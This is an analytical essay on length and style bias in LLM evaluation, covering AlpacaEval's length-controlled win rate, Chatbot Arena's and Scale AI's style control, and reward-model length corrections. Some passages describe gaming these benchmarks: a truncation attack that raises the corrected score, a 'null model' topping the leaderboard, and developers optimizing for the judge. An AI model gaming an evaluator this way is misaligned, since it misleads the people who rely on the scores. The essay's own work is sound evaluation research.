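Up to about 700 words, longer answers kept a small advantage after the correction, as in the prompt test. Between 708 and 913 words, the raw win rate fell by 4 points, but the length-controlled win rate fell by 18, to below that of the shortest answers. Some of the larger drop may reflect worse answers, since asking for 800 words on a simple question encourages padding, and Hu and colleagues' annotators found the longest answers the most redundant. But the 4-point fall in the raw win rate is little evidence of an 18-point fall in quality.

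The form of the regression is a more likely explanation. When nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δ/s) is close to 1 for nearly every instruction, so the length term is almost constant. The data then determine the sum of θ and φ fairly well, but not how to divide it between them. That division, and therefore the corrected score, depends on the few instructions where the two answers had similar lengths. This is the positivity problem again. Here it seems to have hurt a long-winded model, whereas *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests it may have helped one.

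Developers can still raise their scores by tuning response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits and then varied the limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At its best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium, a proprietary model.

The researchers argue that many prompts have no single right length, so they propose adding a word limit to each instruction. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the others in the usual way. This sets the allowed length before the model writes its answer, so there is no need to estimate a length correction afterwards with a regression. In their test, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

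### The truncation attack

The most damaging evidence against the method comes from Dubois and colleagues themselves. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The set's raw win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled win rate without a safeguard was 25.9%.

To see why, suppose an attacker keeps 4 answers out of every 100, each as long as the baseline's and with a 90% chance of winning. The other 96 are fragments that always lose, so the raw win rate is 3.6%. Because the fragments are much shorter than the baseline's answers, a regression with no constraint on φ will attribute their losses to brevity. It will then estimate the model's win rate at equal length using only the four answers the attacker picked, which would give about 90%. The real fit was less extreme, but it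 was wrong in the same way.

The safeguard is regularization, which penalizes large values of φ during fitting. The regression then attributes the losses to the model's general weakness first and only the remainder to length. Regularization cut the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw score.

The attack requires someone to know which answers will win and to ruin the rest, and it does not show that length control prefers a short good answer to a long good one. But a model that isn't gaming the benchmark can have a milder version of the same pattern. Suppose a model writes one vague line when it can't answer a question and a full page, as long as the baseline's, when it can. The regression will attribute some of its failures to brevity and give it too high a score.

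Regularization probably does little to prevent this. Dubois and colleagues chose a strength that had an imperceptible effect on models that weren't designed to game the benchmark, which avoids new distortions but leaves any existing ones in place.

### Two simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two others that members of the AlpacaEval community had proposed. The length-balanced win rate is the average of a model's win rate when its answers are longer than the baseline's and its win rate when they are shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a logistic function of the average length difference, so the divisor is larger for a model that writes more than the baseline on average.

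| Score | Points gained by the truncation attack | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Length balancing is simple to understand but very easy to game. If the few answers the attack leaves intact are slightly longer than the baseline's, they form the entire longer group, which counts for half the score. A 90% win rate in that group and 0% in the other average to 45%, which is about what the attack achieved. Length balancing can also distort the score of a model that isn't gaming the metric. If the model almost always writes more than the baseline, half of its score depends on the few answers that are shorter.

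Length normalization resists the attack better than length control does because it uses only the average length, so an attacker gains nothing extra by choosing which answers to cut. For the same reason, it doesn't penalize a model for writing more on the questions it answers best. However, it applies the same penalty to any two models with the same average length, even if one uses the extra words to explain and the other is padding. Dubois and colleagues preferred length control because it estimates a defined quantity, can be read as a win rate and did slightly better on the other two measures. The table doesn't show which method overcorrects less, because none of its columns measures whether thorough answers got the credit they deserved.

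### What agreement with Chatbot Arena can show

The best-known argument for length control is that it brought AlpacaEval's rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models in both rankings, the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

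GPT-4 Turbo probably favoured length more than Arena's voters did. If they had favoured it equally, removing the preference from only GPT-4 Turbo's ranking should have driven the two rankings apart, but they moved closer together.

The correlation with Arena is much weaker evidence that length control is fair to long answers. Dubois and colleagues used an Arena ranking that had no correction for length, and they acknowledge that Arena's voters may respond to surface features. A score free of length bias should therefore disagree somewhat with that ranking. Also, many of the long-winded models on the leaderboard were open models tuned on preferences, which the raw score probably overrated for several reasons. Moving them down would improve the correlation even if the adjustment treated thorough answers badly. Finally, the 38 models varied so widely in ability that their ranking could be almost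 right even if many of the judgments on individual answers were wrong.

Later measurements gave lower correlations. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.82 across nine models, and *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) reports only 0.30. Correlations over a few models of similar strength are unstable, which may account for part of the spread. A high correlation can also be misleading. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found that another benchmark, MT-Bench, had a 0.90 correlation with Arena but only 22.6% agreement on a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the rankings.

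A fairer comparison became possible after Arena introduced its own correction for style. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared benchmarks with the style-controlled Arena ranking of 23 models, once using each benchmark alone and once averaging its ranking with that of IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions. Length control made no consistent difference to AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena ranking, raising it from 0.891 to 0.925 in one comparison and lowering it from 0.761 to 0.746 in the other.

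### Comparisons with checkable answers

AlpacaEval and Arena have no answer keys, so we can't use them to check whether a correction penalizes long answers that are right. A direct test would apply length control to questions with known answers and compare the corrected win rates with accuracy.

The nearest available evidence comes from *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, which fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 20 different ways. For each run, it reports the change in length-controlled win rate, in answer length, and in accuracy on two versions of MixEval-Hard. If length control favoured terse answers, the runs that shortened the model's answers should have gained more in win rate than their change in accuracy justified.

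Only four runs shortened the answers, and they do not fit that prediction. The two that shortened them most, by 437 and 395 characters, lost 5.7 and 2.4 points of length-controlled win rate. Their best accuracy changed by −1.0 and +0.8 points on one version of MixEval-Hard and rose by more than 4 points on the other. The remaining two shortened answers less, gained between 2 and 3 points of win rate, and improved modestly in accuracy.

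Among the runs that lengthened the answers, the win rate had errors in both directions. One run added 10,001 characters to the average answer and still gained 1.9 points of win rate, even though its best accuracy on the first version fell by 6.5 points. The run with the largest accuracy gain added 520 characters and gained 5.1 points of win rate, less than another run with shorter answers and a smaller accuracy gain.

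These results are weak evidence against the claim that length control favours brevity. However, they compare whole models on two different sets of questions, and the accuracy figures come from the best of 18 checkpoints in each run. A model could lose credit for many long correct answers without the loss being visible in these results.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

The public leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, and includes no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software vendor Klu. In August 2025, the maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge, but its scores are not comparable with the published ones, which came from a different judge.

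The top of the leaderboard also suggests that developers had learned to optimize for the judge. The highest entry, with a length-controlled win rate of 86.46%, is a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the instruction. Researchers submitted it to show that the benchmark could be gamed. Among the ordinary entries, a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 76.7%. GPT-4o, a much stronger general model, scored 57.5% in a different snapshot, from July 2024. Klu warns against close comparisons between the two snapshots, but the small model's 19-point lead is hard to attribute to greater general ability. Length control was not meant to prevent this kind of gaming, since it removes only the part of the judge's preference that is associated with length.

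Researchers nevertheless kept using the score to compare training methods, and some also use it to compare reward models. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) uses the length-controlled win rate on the grounds that it correlates best with Chatbot Arena, citing the 2024 result. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports both the raw and length-controlled rates. Reporting both is more informative because it shows how much of a model's score depends on the correction. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, for instance, training a Llama 3 model to obey word limits cut its average answer from 188 words to 158. Its raw win rate fell from 7.8% to 7.2% while its length-controlled win rate rose from 13.9% to 15.7%, so whether the model improved depends on whether the 30 words it dropped were useful to readers.

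## Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's style control corrects people's votes for length and formatting, much as AlpacaEval's length control corrects a language model's verdicts for length. LMSYS, the research group that launched the site in 2023, introduced style control in *Does style matter?* in August 2024. The site later became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena.

Many users found the ranking at the time odd because GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than people expected from using them. LMSYS wanted to know how much of this was due to the style of the answers rather than their content.

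### Adding style to the regression

Arena's ordinary scores are Bradley–Terry scores, which come from a logistic regression on all the votes, with one coefficient for each model. Style control adds a term for each of four style features: token length and the numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For a battle between answers A and B, the formula becomes

log-odds that A wins = score of A − score of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

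Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The regression estimates the scores and the γs together. The style-controlled ranking uses only the scores, which predict how often one model would beat another if their answers matched in all four features.

To compare two answers on a feature, LMSYS divides the difference by the sum, (A − B)/(A + B), and then normalizes the result. Before that last step, the length term works out as follows:

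- 520 tokens against 500: 20/1,020, or about 0.02
- 40 tokens against 20: 20/60, or about 0.33

The gap is 20 tokens in both pairs, but it counts 17 times as much for the short answers. AlpacaEval's length term uses the plain difference, so it would be the same for both pairs. Arena's measure depends only on the ratio of the lengths, so any doubling gives 0.33, whether from 20 tokens to 40 or from 500 to 1,000.

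That makes sense for perceived length, but less so for content. In the £80 coat example, the answer that shows the working is more than ten times as long as "£54.", so the value is above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1. A few sentences of useful explanation can therefore count as a very large difference in style.

The other major difference from AlpacaEval is that all models share the same γs, so the adjustment for extra length is the same for every model. Sharing also makes the truncation attack much harder, because one model's truncated answers would barely change a coefficient estimated from all models' battles.

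Including a term for each model also helps separate the effect of length from the effect of model strength. If strong models write longer answers than weak ones, longer answers will win more often even if voters don't care about length. The model scores account for that pattern, so the length coefficient depends mainly on whether a model does better than usual against a given opponent when its answer is longer than usual relative to the opponent's.

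### How much style matters to voters

LMSYS published coefficients for three versions of the regression. Each win chance in the table is for an answer one standard deviation higher on that feature than an answer from an equally strong model, with the other features equal. These figures assume that normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does.

| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Win chance | Coefficient, markdown only | Coefficient, length only |
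|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 0.044 | – |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 0.056 | – |

Length matters far more than the other style features. If one standard deviation of the relative length difference were 0.33, the value when one answer is twice as long as the other, the longer answer would win 56% of the time. An answer three times as long as its rival would win 59% of the time, and a 520-token answer would beat a 500-token one 50.4% of the time.

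The markdown columns also show that a coefficient can pick up the effect of a correlated feature missing from the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because answers with more lists tend to be longer. The length term can pick up the effect of correct detail in the same way.

### The ranking changes of August 2024

These are some of the changes in rank that LMSYS reported:

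| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both | Hard prompts, no control | Hard prompts, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

LMSYS wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, but this overstates the Llama model's rise. It stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts, although it pulled ahead of models that had been tied with it. Five models shared sixth place before style control, and afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth. When scores are this close, a small change in score can mean a large change in rank.

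Controlling for formatting moved some models more than its small coefficients would suggest. Claude 3 Opus gained two places when only length was controlled and eight when only markdown was. The correction to a model's score is roughly the coefficient multiplied by the average difference in formatting between its answers and its opponents', so a model that formats much less than its rivals can gain a lot even when the coefficient is small. The markdown-only control also includes some of the effect of length, as the list coefficient showed.

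The changes were consistent with users' complaints, which is mildly reassuring. But when the length coefficient is positive, a model that writes more than its opponents loses points for it, whatever the extra text contains. GPT-4o-mini would have fallen in the same way whether its long answers were padded or more thorough, and LMSYS had no separate measure of substance to tell which they were.

### Emoji and tone

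In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to control for emoji count and tone. Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With these controls added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for an expressive style, dropped in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

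The new coefficients were small. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). The coefficients for tone were −0.043 for negative, −0.026 for neutral, 0.015 for positive and 0.029 for very positive. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, which had hardly changed since the previous August.

The raw win rates showed larger differences. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates don't control for differences between the models or in the quality of the answers, so they are weak evidence of the effect of tone alone. Very negative replies also beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me", where the user asks for a harsh reply.

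Some of LMArena's sample replies show how hard it is to separate tone from substance. Its "very negative" example answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply correctly says that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the "negative" example, the chatbot criticizes the wording of a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, then answers seven instead of one. Correcting for tone is fair if voters penalize the first reply for its bluntness, but if they penalize the second for being wrong, the same correction undoes a penalty the model deserved.

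### Arena's method today

Style control began as an optional view of the leaderboard and later became the default, probably between April and July 2025. Arena's own pages don't give the exact date. In April 2025, LMArena was still comparing its style-controlled ranking with an uncorrected "overall" ranking. The company has logged every change of method since July 2025 in a public changelog, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). On August 26, 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry scores the default for the Search leaderboard while staff studied how style works in search, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This exception implies that style control was already the default elsewhere, and no earlier changelog entry announces the switch.

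The core of the method is still a Bradley–Terry regression with added terms, according to Arena's *FAQ*. LMArena released the code in a public package, Arena-Rank, so that outsiders could reproduce the rankings. The regression now gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so that new models with few battles are treated fairly. The standard correction still doesn't seem to include tone or emoji. The data that LMArena (2025) released that July included token and markdown counts for style control but no tone labels, and the changelog lists no later addition.

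Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, but it publishes only one version of its web development, image and video rankings. Readers who think voters are entitled to prefer long answers can therefore use the uncorrected text ranking. That choice has some merit because Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. A shopper who wants only the price of a coat and a student who wants to see each step of a solution can each vote for the length they need. However, voters cannot always tell whether a long, confident answer is right.

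On May 12, 2026, Arena added two more terms to the regression for these four rankings. Since March it had been turning 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles, and it found two biases in the resulting votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier replies.

The left-hand bias is easy to remove. If the site assigns sides at random, position is unrelated to quality, so correcting for it doesn't remove any advantage that comes from better answers. The same-organization term is more like length, because the effect may partly reflect quality. In its 2025 data, LMArena found that Gemini models did better when the preceding reply came from another Gemini model. Voters may like consistency, but a model may also write a better continuation of a conversation that resembles its own work. A coefficient for shared organization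 would remove both advantages.

The new votes also changed the mix of questions. Arena reports that these conversations lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding, where a long answer is more likely to be justified.

### When the longer answer is also the better one

When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that the method's central weakness is that the analysis is observational, and length may correlate with quality in ways that the regression doesn't account for. LMSYS gave the example of a reasoning question on which one model writes out its intermediate steps (chain of thought), which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right.

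Arena's model scores don't prevent this omitted-variable error. When two equally strong models are compared and the answer with the steps wins, the scores can't account for the result, so the regression raises the length coefficient. This results in a larger length penalty for every model in the ranking.

The size of the published length coefficient limits how much style control can wrongly lower a model's win rate. If a model's answers are on average one standard deviation longer than its opponents', the length term subtracts 0.249 from its log-odds, which lowers a 56.2% win rate to 50%. This wrongly removes about six points if voters have no preference for length itself and the extra text is all useful, or about three if half of the coefficient is bias. Most models probably have a smaller average difference, because much of the variation in relative length is from battle to battle. Six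 points would still be enough to reorder models that are nearly level, as those in the 2024 rankings were.

A single coefficient also averages over different kinds of question. *VisionArena*, a study of conversations about images, found that style heavily influenced votes on open-ended tasks such as captions and humour, and that models tuned for style did markedly better on these than on other tasks. If voters care about presentation in a joke and correctness in a calculation, a coefficient fitted to both will undercorrect for style in the joke and overcorrect in the calculation. LMArena has found that its style coefficients are fairly stable over time, but that doesn't solve this problem, because a coefficient reflecting a constant mixture of bias and quality would be just as stable.

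### A test on closely matched models

Liu (2026) tried to separate style from quality using the 140,000 battles that LMArena released in 2025, about 98,000 of which were usable. Liu fitted a logistic regression to predict the winner of each battle from 11 features of the pair of answers, including word count, bold text, bullet points, paragraph count, reading level and a score for flattery. The regression used no information about the content of the answers or which models wrote them.

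The regression reached an AUC of 0.656, meaning it had a 65.6% chance of ranking a randomly chosen winning answer above a randomly chosen losing one, compared with 50% for guessing. Style features helped predict which answer won, but only slightly. They improved on a constant prediction by 4.4% as measured by McFadden's R², a common measure of fit. Word count was the strongest predictor. Flattery had no significant effect, and more bullet points slightly reduced the chance of winning.

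Better models may simply write longer answers, so Liu also looked at close battles, in which the two models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. In these battles, the models' identities barely predicted the winner (AUC 0.53), while style still had some predictive power (AUC 0.585). The coefficient for word count fell by 76%, from 0.58 to 0.14, and paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Liu concludes that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models, and that the top of the leaderboard has become a "beauty pageant".

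Liu's regression has no terms for the models, so when a strong, wordy model beats a weak, terse one, the word-count coefficient absorbs the difference in strength. Matching the models removes much of this effect, so the coefficient should fall. Arena's regression already accounts for differences in strength through its model scores, so Liu's fall from 0.58 to 0.14 doesn't prove that three quarters of Arena's length coefficient is quality. A smaller problem is that the two sets of coefficients come from different features, so Liu's 0.14 and Arena's 0.24 aren't on a common scale.

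Matching on win rate may also have made the coefficient too small. Suppose a terse model gives excellent answers, a wordy model gives mediocre ones, and voters' preference for length brings both to the same win rate. The two count as evenly matched, and when they meet, the longer answer wins about half the time. Length then appears not to matter, even though the wordy model keeps up only because of it. Word count also overlaps with paragraph count and bullet points, so their coefficients may include some of its effect, much as the coefficient for lists included the effect of length in LMSYS's markdown-only version.

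Neither regression accounts for how a model's knowledge varies by topic, as in the earlier example of tax and gardening. Some of the 0.14 could therefore reflect quality, and so could some of the predictive power of paragraphs and bullets, since a well-organized explanation has more of both. This also undermines the beauty-pageant conclusion, because an AUC of 0.585 for style between matched models is compatible with voters rewarding clear explanations.

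Arena's shared coefficient probably does carry some quality, because the mechanism that LMSYS described is so ordinary. But Liu's analysis doesn't measure how much.

### Scale AI's version

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, launched a rival leaderboard in September 2025. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), people use a chat application as they normally would, and it occasionally offers them a second, anonymous answer from another model to compare with the one they were about to get.

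Scale AI also adds style terms to a Bradley–Terry regression, but it uses a different set, which consists of the differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. The token term is a plain difference, so 520 tokens against 500 counts the same as 40 against 20. Another term adjusts for any advantage held by the model that was already in the conversation.

Before any correction, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale AI gives the direction of each style effect but not the coefficients. Users preferred longer answers, richer formatting and, surprisingly, slower loading. The table shows how each correction changed some of the ranks.

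| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4, thinking | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and dropped the most after the length correction. Scale AI interprets this drop as a sign that users' preference for longer answers had inflated the models' scores. That may be true, but the drop doesn't prove it, for the same reason as with GPT-4o-mini. Scale AI also warns that unobserved confounders could explain the link between style and preference.

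The case for correcting for markdown is stronger. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often returned plain text through the interface that Scale AI used, and users rated them lower for it. A developer can fix this by instructing the model to use markdown, so it is reasonable to exclude formatting from a measure of ability. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth.

The correction for loading time is more doubtful. Models that reason before answering take longer, so if users preferred some slow answers because they were better, the correction removes credit for the reasoning. Scale AI suggests that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but in its own data the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Before style control, Claude Opus 4 ranked sixth both with and without thinking. Afterwards, the ordinary version ranked third and the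 thinking version eighth.

By November 2025, style control had larger effects on rank. Among the 22 models in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* update, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from a tie for first without style control to 12th with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 8th to 17th and DeepSeek-R1 from 13th to 21st, while o3 rises from 17th to 11th.

Scale AI also reported that GPT-5 did worse the more it reasoned, with or without style control. With style control, the low, medium and high reasoning settings ranked 14th, 19th and 21st. Without it, they ranked 18th, 18th and 20th. Most of the apparent harm from extra reasoning appears only with style control, which includes a penalty for slow answers. It would be useful to know how the three settings rank when the regression controls for length and markdown but not loading time.

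### Has anyone shown that it punishes correct detail?

Published analyses show that style control could demote a model for correct detail, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. LMSYS described how the error might arise, Liu found that the apparent effect of length depends heavily on which models are compared, and Scale AI found that the correction can move a model by eleven places. None of them checked whether the demoted models' longer answers were more accurate than competing answers. The opposite claim, that the correction removes only padding and decoration, is no better supported.

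In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown. A markdown trial would be simple. The site could show half of the voters an answer with its formatting and the other half the same answer as plain text, and any difference in votes would be the effect of formatting. Length is harder to vary on its own, which is also a problem in the rewriting tests. Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, lists no correction based on either kind of trial.

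The existing data would allow an easier test. LMArena's release includes full conversations and labels the ones that involve mathematics. A researcher could check the answers to questions that have a definite solution, add a term for correctness to the regression, and measure how the length coefficient changes. When LMSYS added length to a regression that had only markdown terms, the coefficient for lists fell by almost three quarters. A similar fall in the length coefficient would mean that style control had been penalizing models for correct answers.

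## Ways to make a reward model ignore length

Length control and style control adjust the results of an evaluation. Developers have six main ways to correct a reward model, whose scores shape what the policy learns:

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | What it assumes about length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Rewards, token counts and a constant | Subtracts the same amount for every token | Every extra token is overrated by the same amount |
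| Balanced or rewritten pairs | Preference pairs | The training data | Length alone shouldn't predict the winner |
| Separate heads | Preference pairs and lengths | Discards the part of the score that tracks length | Quality is uncorrelated with length |
| Trend subtraction | A batch of scored answers | Subtracts the typical reward at each length | Longer answers are no better on average |
| Trend fitting in training | Preference pairs and a small second network | Retrains the model until its scores don't follow the trend | As above |
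| Conditioning on requested length | Prompts with added length limits | Teaches the model to compare length with the request | Length matters when the user asks for it |

The usual evidence for these methods is a lower correlation between reward and length, or a higher length-controlled win rate for policies trained on the corrected rewards. Neither can show that long correct answers still score well. A reward model that scored answers at random would also have no correlation with length, and AlpacaEval, which reports the length-controlled win rate, has no answer key. A more useful test is whether accuracy drops on pairs in which the longer answer is correct, or at least the one people preferred.

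### Subtracting a fixed amount per token

The simplest correction is a length penalty on the reward model's score:

corrected reward = reward − α × number of tokens

The developer chooses the constant α. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a correct 400-token answer and 1.5 to a wrong 100-token answer.

| α | Correct, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.004 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
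| 0.006 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The order reverses when α times the extra tokens exceeds the gap between the original scores. Here, that happens when α is above 1.5 / 300 = 0.005. If the correct answer had needed 1,000 tokens with the same lead, the limit would have been 1.5 / 900, or about 0.0017. A penalty of 0.004 therefore keeps the order of the first pair but reverses the second.

Part of the original gap may be length bias. If the reward model overrates each token by 0.002, then 0.6 of the 1.5-point gap is bias and 0.9 is quality. An α of 0.002 would remove exactly the bias. This pair's ranking would hold even if the penalty were more than twice that size, but a pair with the same length difference and a quality gap of 0.15 would reverse just above 0.0025.

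The right α also depends on the reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of 0.001 per character on a range of reward models. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the penalty moved the correlation between length and reward from −0.04 to −0.30, creating a bias towards short answers. Eurus-RM-7b gives scores that run into the hundreds, so the same penalty had no visible effect and the correlation stayed at 0.31.

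*Think When You Need* (2025) describes a length penalty that can't push an answer below one that originally scored lower. The penalty is the gap between the answer's score and the next lower score, multiplied by the fraction of answers in the group that are shorter and scored at least as well. This fraction is always below one, so the penalty is always smaller than the gap.

This protects long correct answers that the reward model already ranks properly, but it also leaves the model's mistakes in place. With the invented scores for the £80 coat, the padded answer's score would drop from 2.6 to 2.45, which is still higher than the short correct answer's 2.0.

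### How a length term changes the training signal

In many forms of reinforcement learning, the policy generates a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, often divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

A length term can change the sign of an answer's advantage even when it doesn't change that answer's reward. Suppose four answers have rewards of 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, so the average is 1.7. The first and third are short, and each gets a bonus of 0.3, which raises the average to 1.85. The second answer still has a reward of 1.8, but its advantage falls from +0.1 to −0.05. The third answer, which had a lower reward than the second before the bonus, now has an advantage of +0.05.

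In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR³, a method that rescales rewards by length, to stored groups of answers. It reversed the sign of 11.73% of advantages when the rewards were graded scores, compared with 0.30% when they converted the same scores to two values, as in pass-or-fail grading. Graded scores within a group are often close together, so a small length term can reorder them.

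Their alternative, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for such answers. The bonus is smaller when the reward model's quality scores for these answers differ clearly, and it cannot change the sign of any advantage.

They trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and compared the methods at settings that shortened answers by about 30%. The table shows the results for GLM-4.7-Flash. GRLC is a method from NVIDIA that also adds length to the reward. The third column shows how much of the improvement over the starting model each method kept.

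| Training | Reduction in length | Quality gain kept | Hard prompts | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | 0% | 100% | 60.2 | 40.1 |
| GR³ | 33.6% | 70.2% | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| GRLC | 31.5% | 68.3% | 49.2 | 37.3 |
| QGLAS | 31.9% | 98.4% | 59.3 | 39.0 |

For Qwen3-4B, GR³ and GRLC kept about 75% of the gain and QGLAS kept 102%.

GPT-4.1 judged the responses to the hard prompts and may score longer answers higher. But the three length-control methods shortened responses by similar amounts, so this bias can't easily explain a gap of nearly ten points between them. The lengths include the model's thinking, so the visible answers could still have differed in length. The comparison is fairly good evidence that a badly placed length term makes responses worse.

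It is weaker evidence about long correct answers. Weng and colleagues didn't check whether the answers with reversed signs were correct, and some reversals may have been justified. QGLAS relies entirely on the reward model to determine which answers to encourage, and the model they used, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, showed some length bias in Zhou and colleagues' rewriting test. Reversed signs also can't be the whole explanation, because a version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus preserved every sign and still lost substantially more quality.

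### Balancing and rewriting the training pairs

Developers can also change the training data instead of the scoring formula. If the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 training pairs, dropping 200 of those 600 leaves 400 wins each for longer and shorter answers, so length no longer predicts the winner. A finer version groups the pairs by length difference and balances each group separately.

Balancing doesn't teach the model that short answers are better, and the 400 remaining wins for longer answers can still teach it what useful detail looks like. But if longer answers won more often because their explanations were better, balancing discards evidence that explanations help. Balancing also doesn't always work. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the changes to training data that Singhal and colleagues tried either made the reward model less accurate or left a sizeable correlation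 with length.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite answers from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, while others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or substituting information.

They then found that, for 47% of pairs, changing only the length usually reversed a reference model's verdict. Suppose the model preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, but preferred B once A had been cut to B's length. The new training data would then include one pair in which B is preferred to the shortened A, and another in which A is preferred to a version of A with the same length but worse content.

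The second kind of pair should protect useful detail. The first is riskier because its label comes from a model's reversed preference, whereas people had originally preferred the long answer. If the rewrite dropped a necessary step, the lost content would explain the reversal. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning, but it rejected well under 1% of them. They also started only from pairs in which the longer answer had won, so they never looked for the opposite error, in which a reward model wrongly favours the shorter answer.

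Their main test of length bias, which they call length-controlled accuracy, can't detect that error either, because it uses only Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred a much shorter answer. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. They also used RewardBench, a set of comparisons with a labelled better answer. The table shows the accuracy of one reward model before and after full retraining on the new pairs.

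| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| Arena, shorter answer preferred | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The retrained model is more balanced, as Kim and colleagues say, but every figure in the last column is within three points of 50%, which is what guessing would produce. On the harder RewardBench-2, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1% on factual questions and fell from 35.0% to 24.4% on mathematics. Accuracy on mathematics may have fallen because the model marks down worked solutions, but the results aren't broken down by length, so it's hard to tell.

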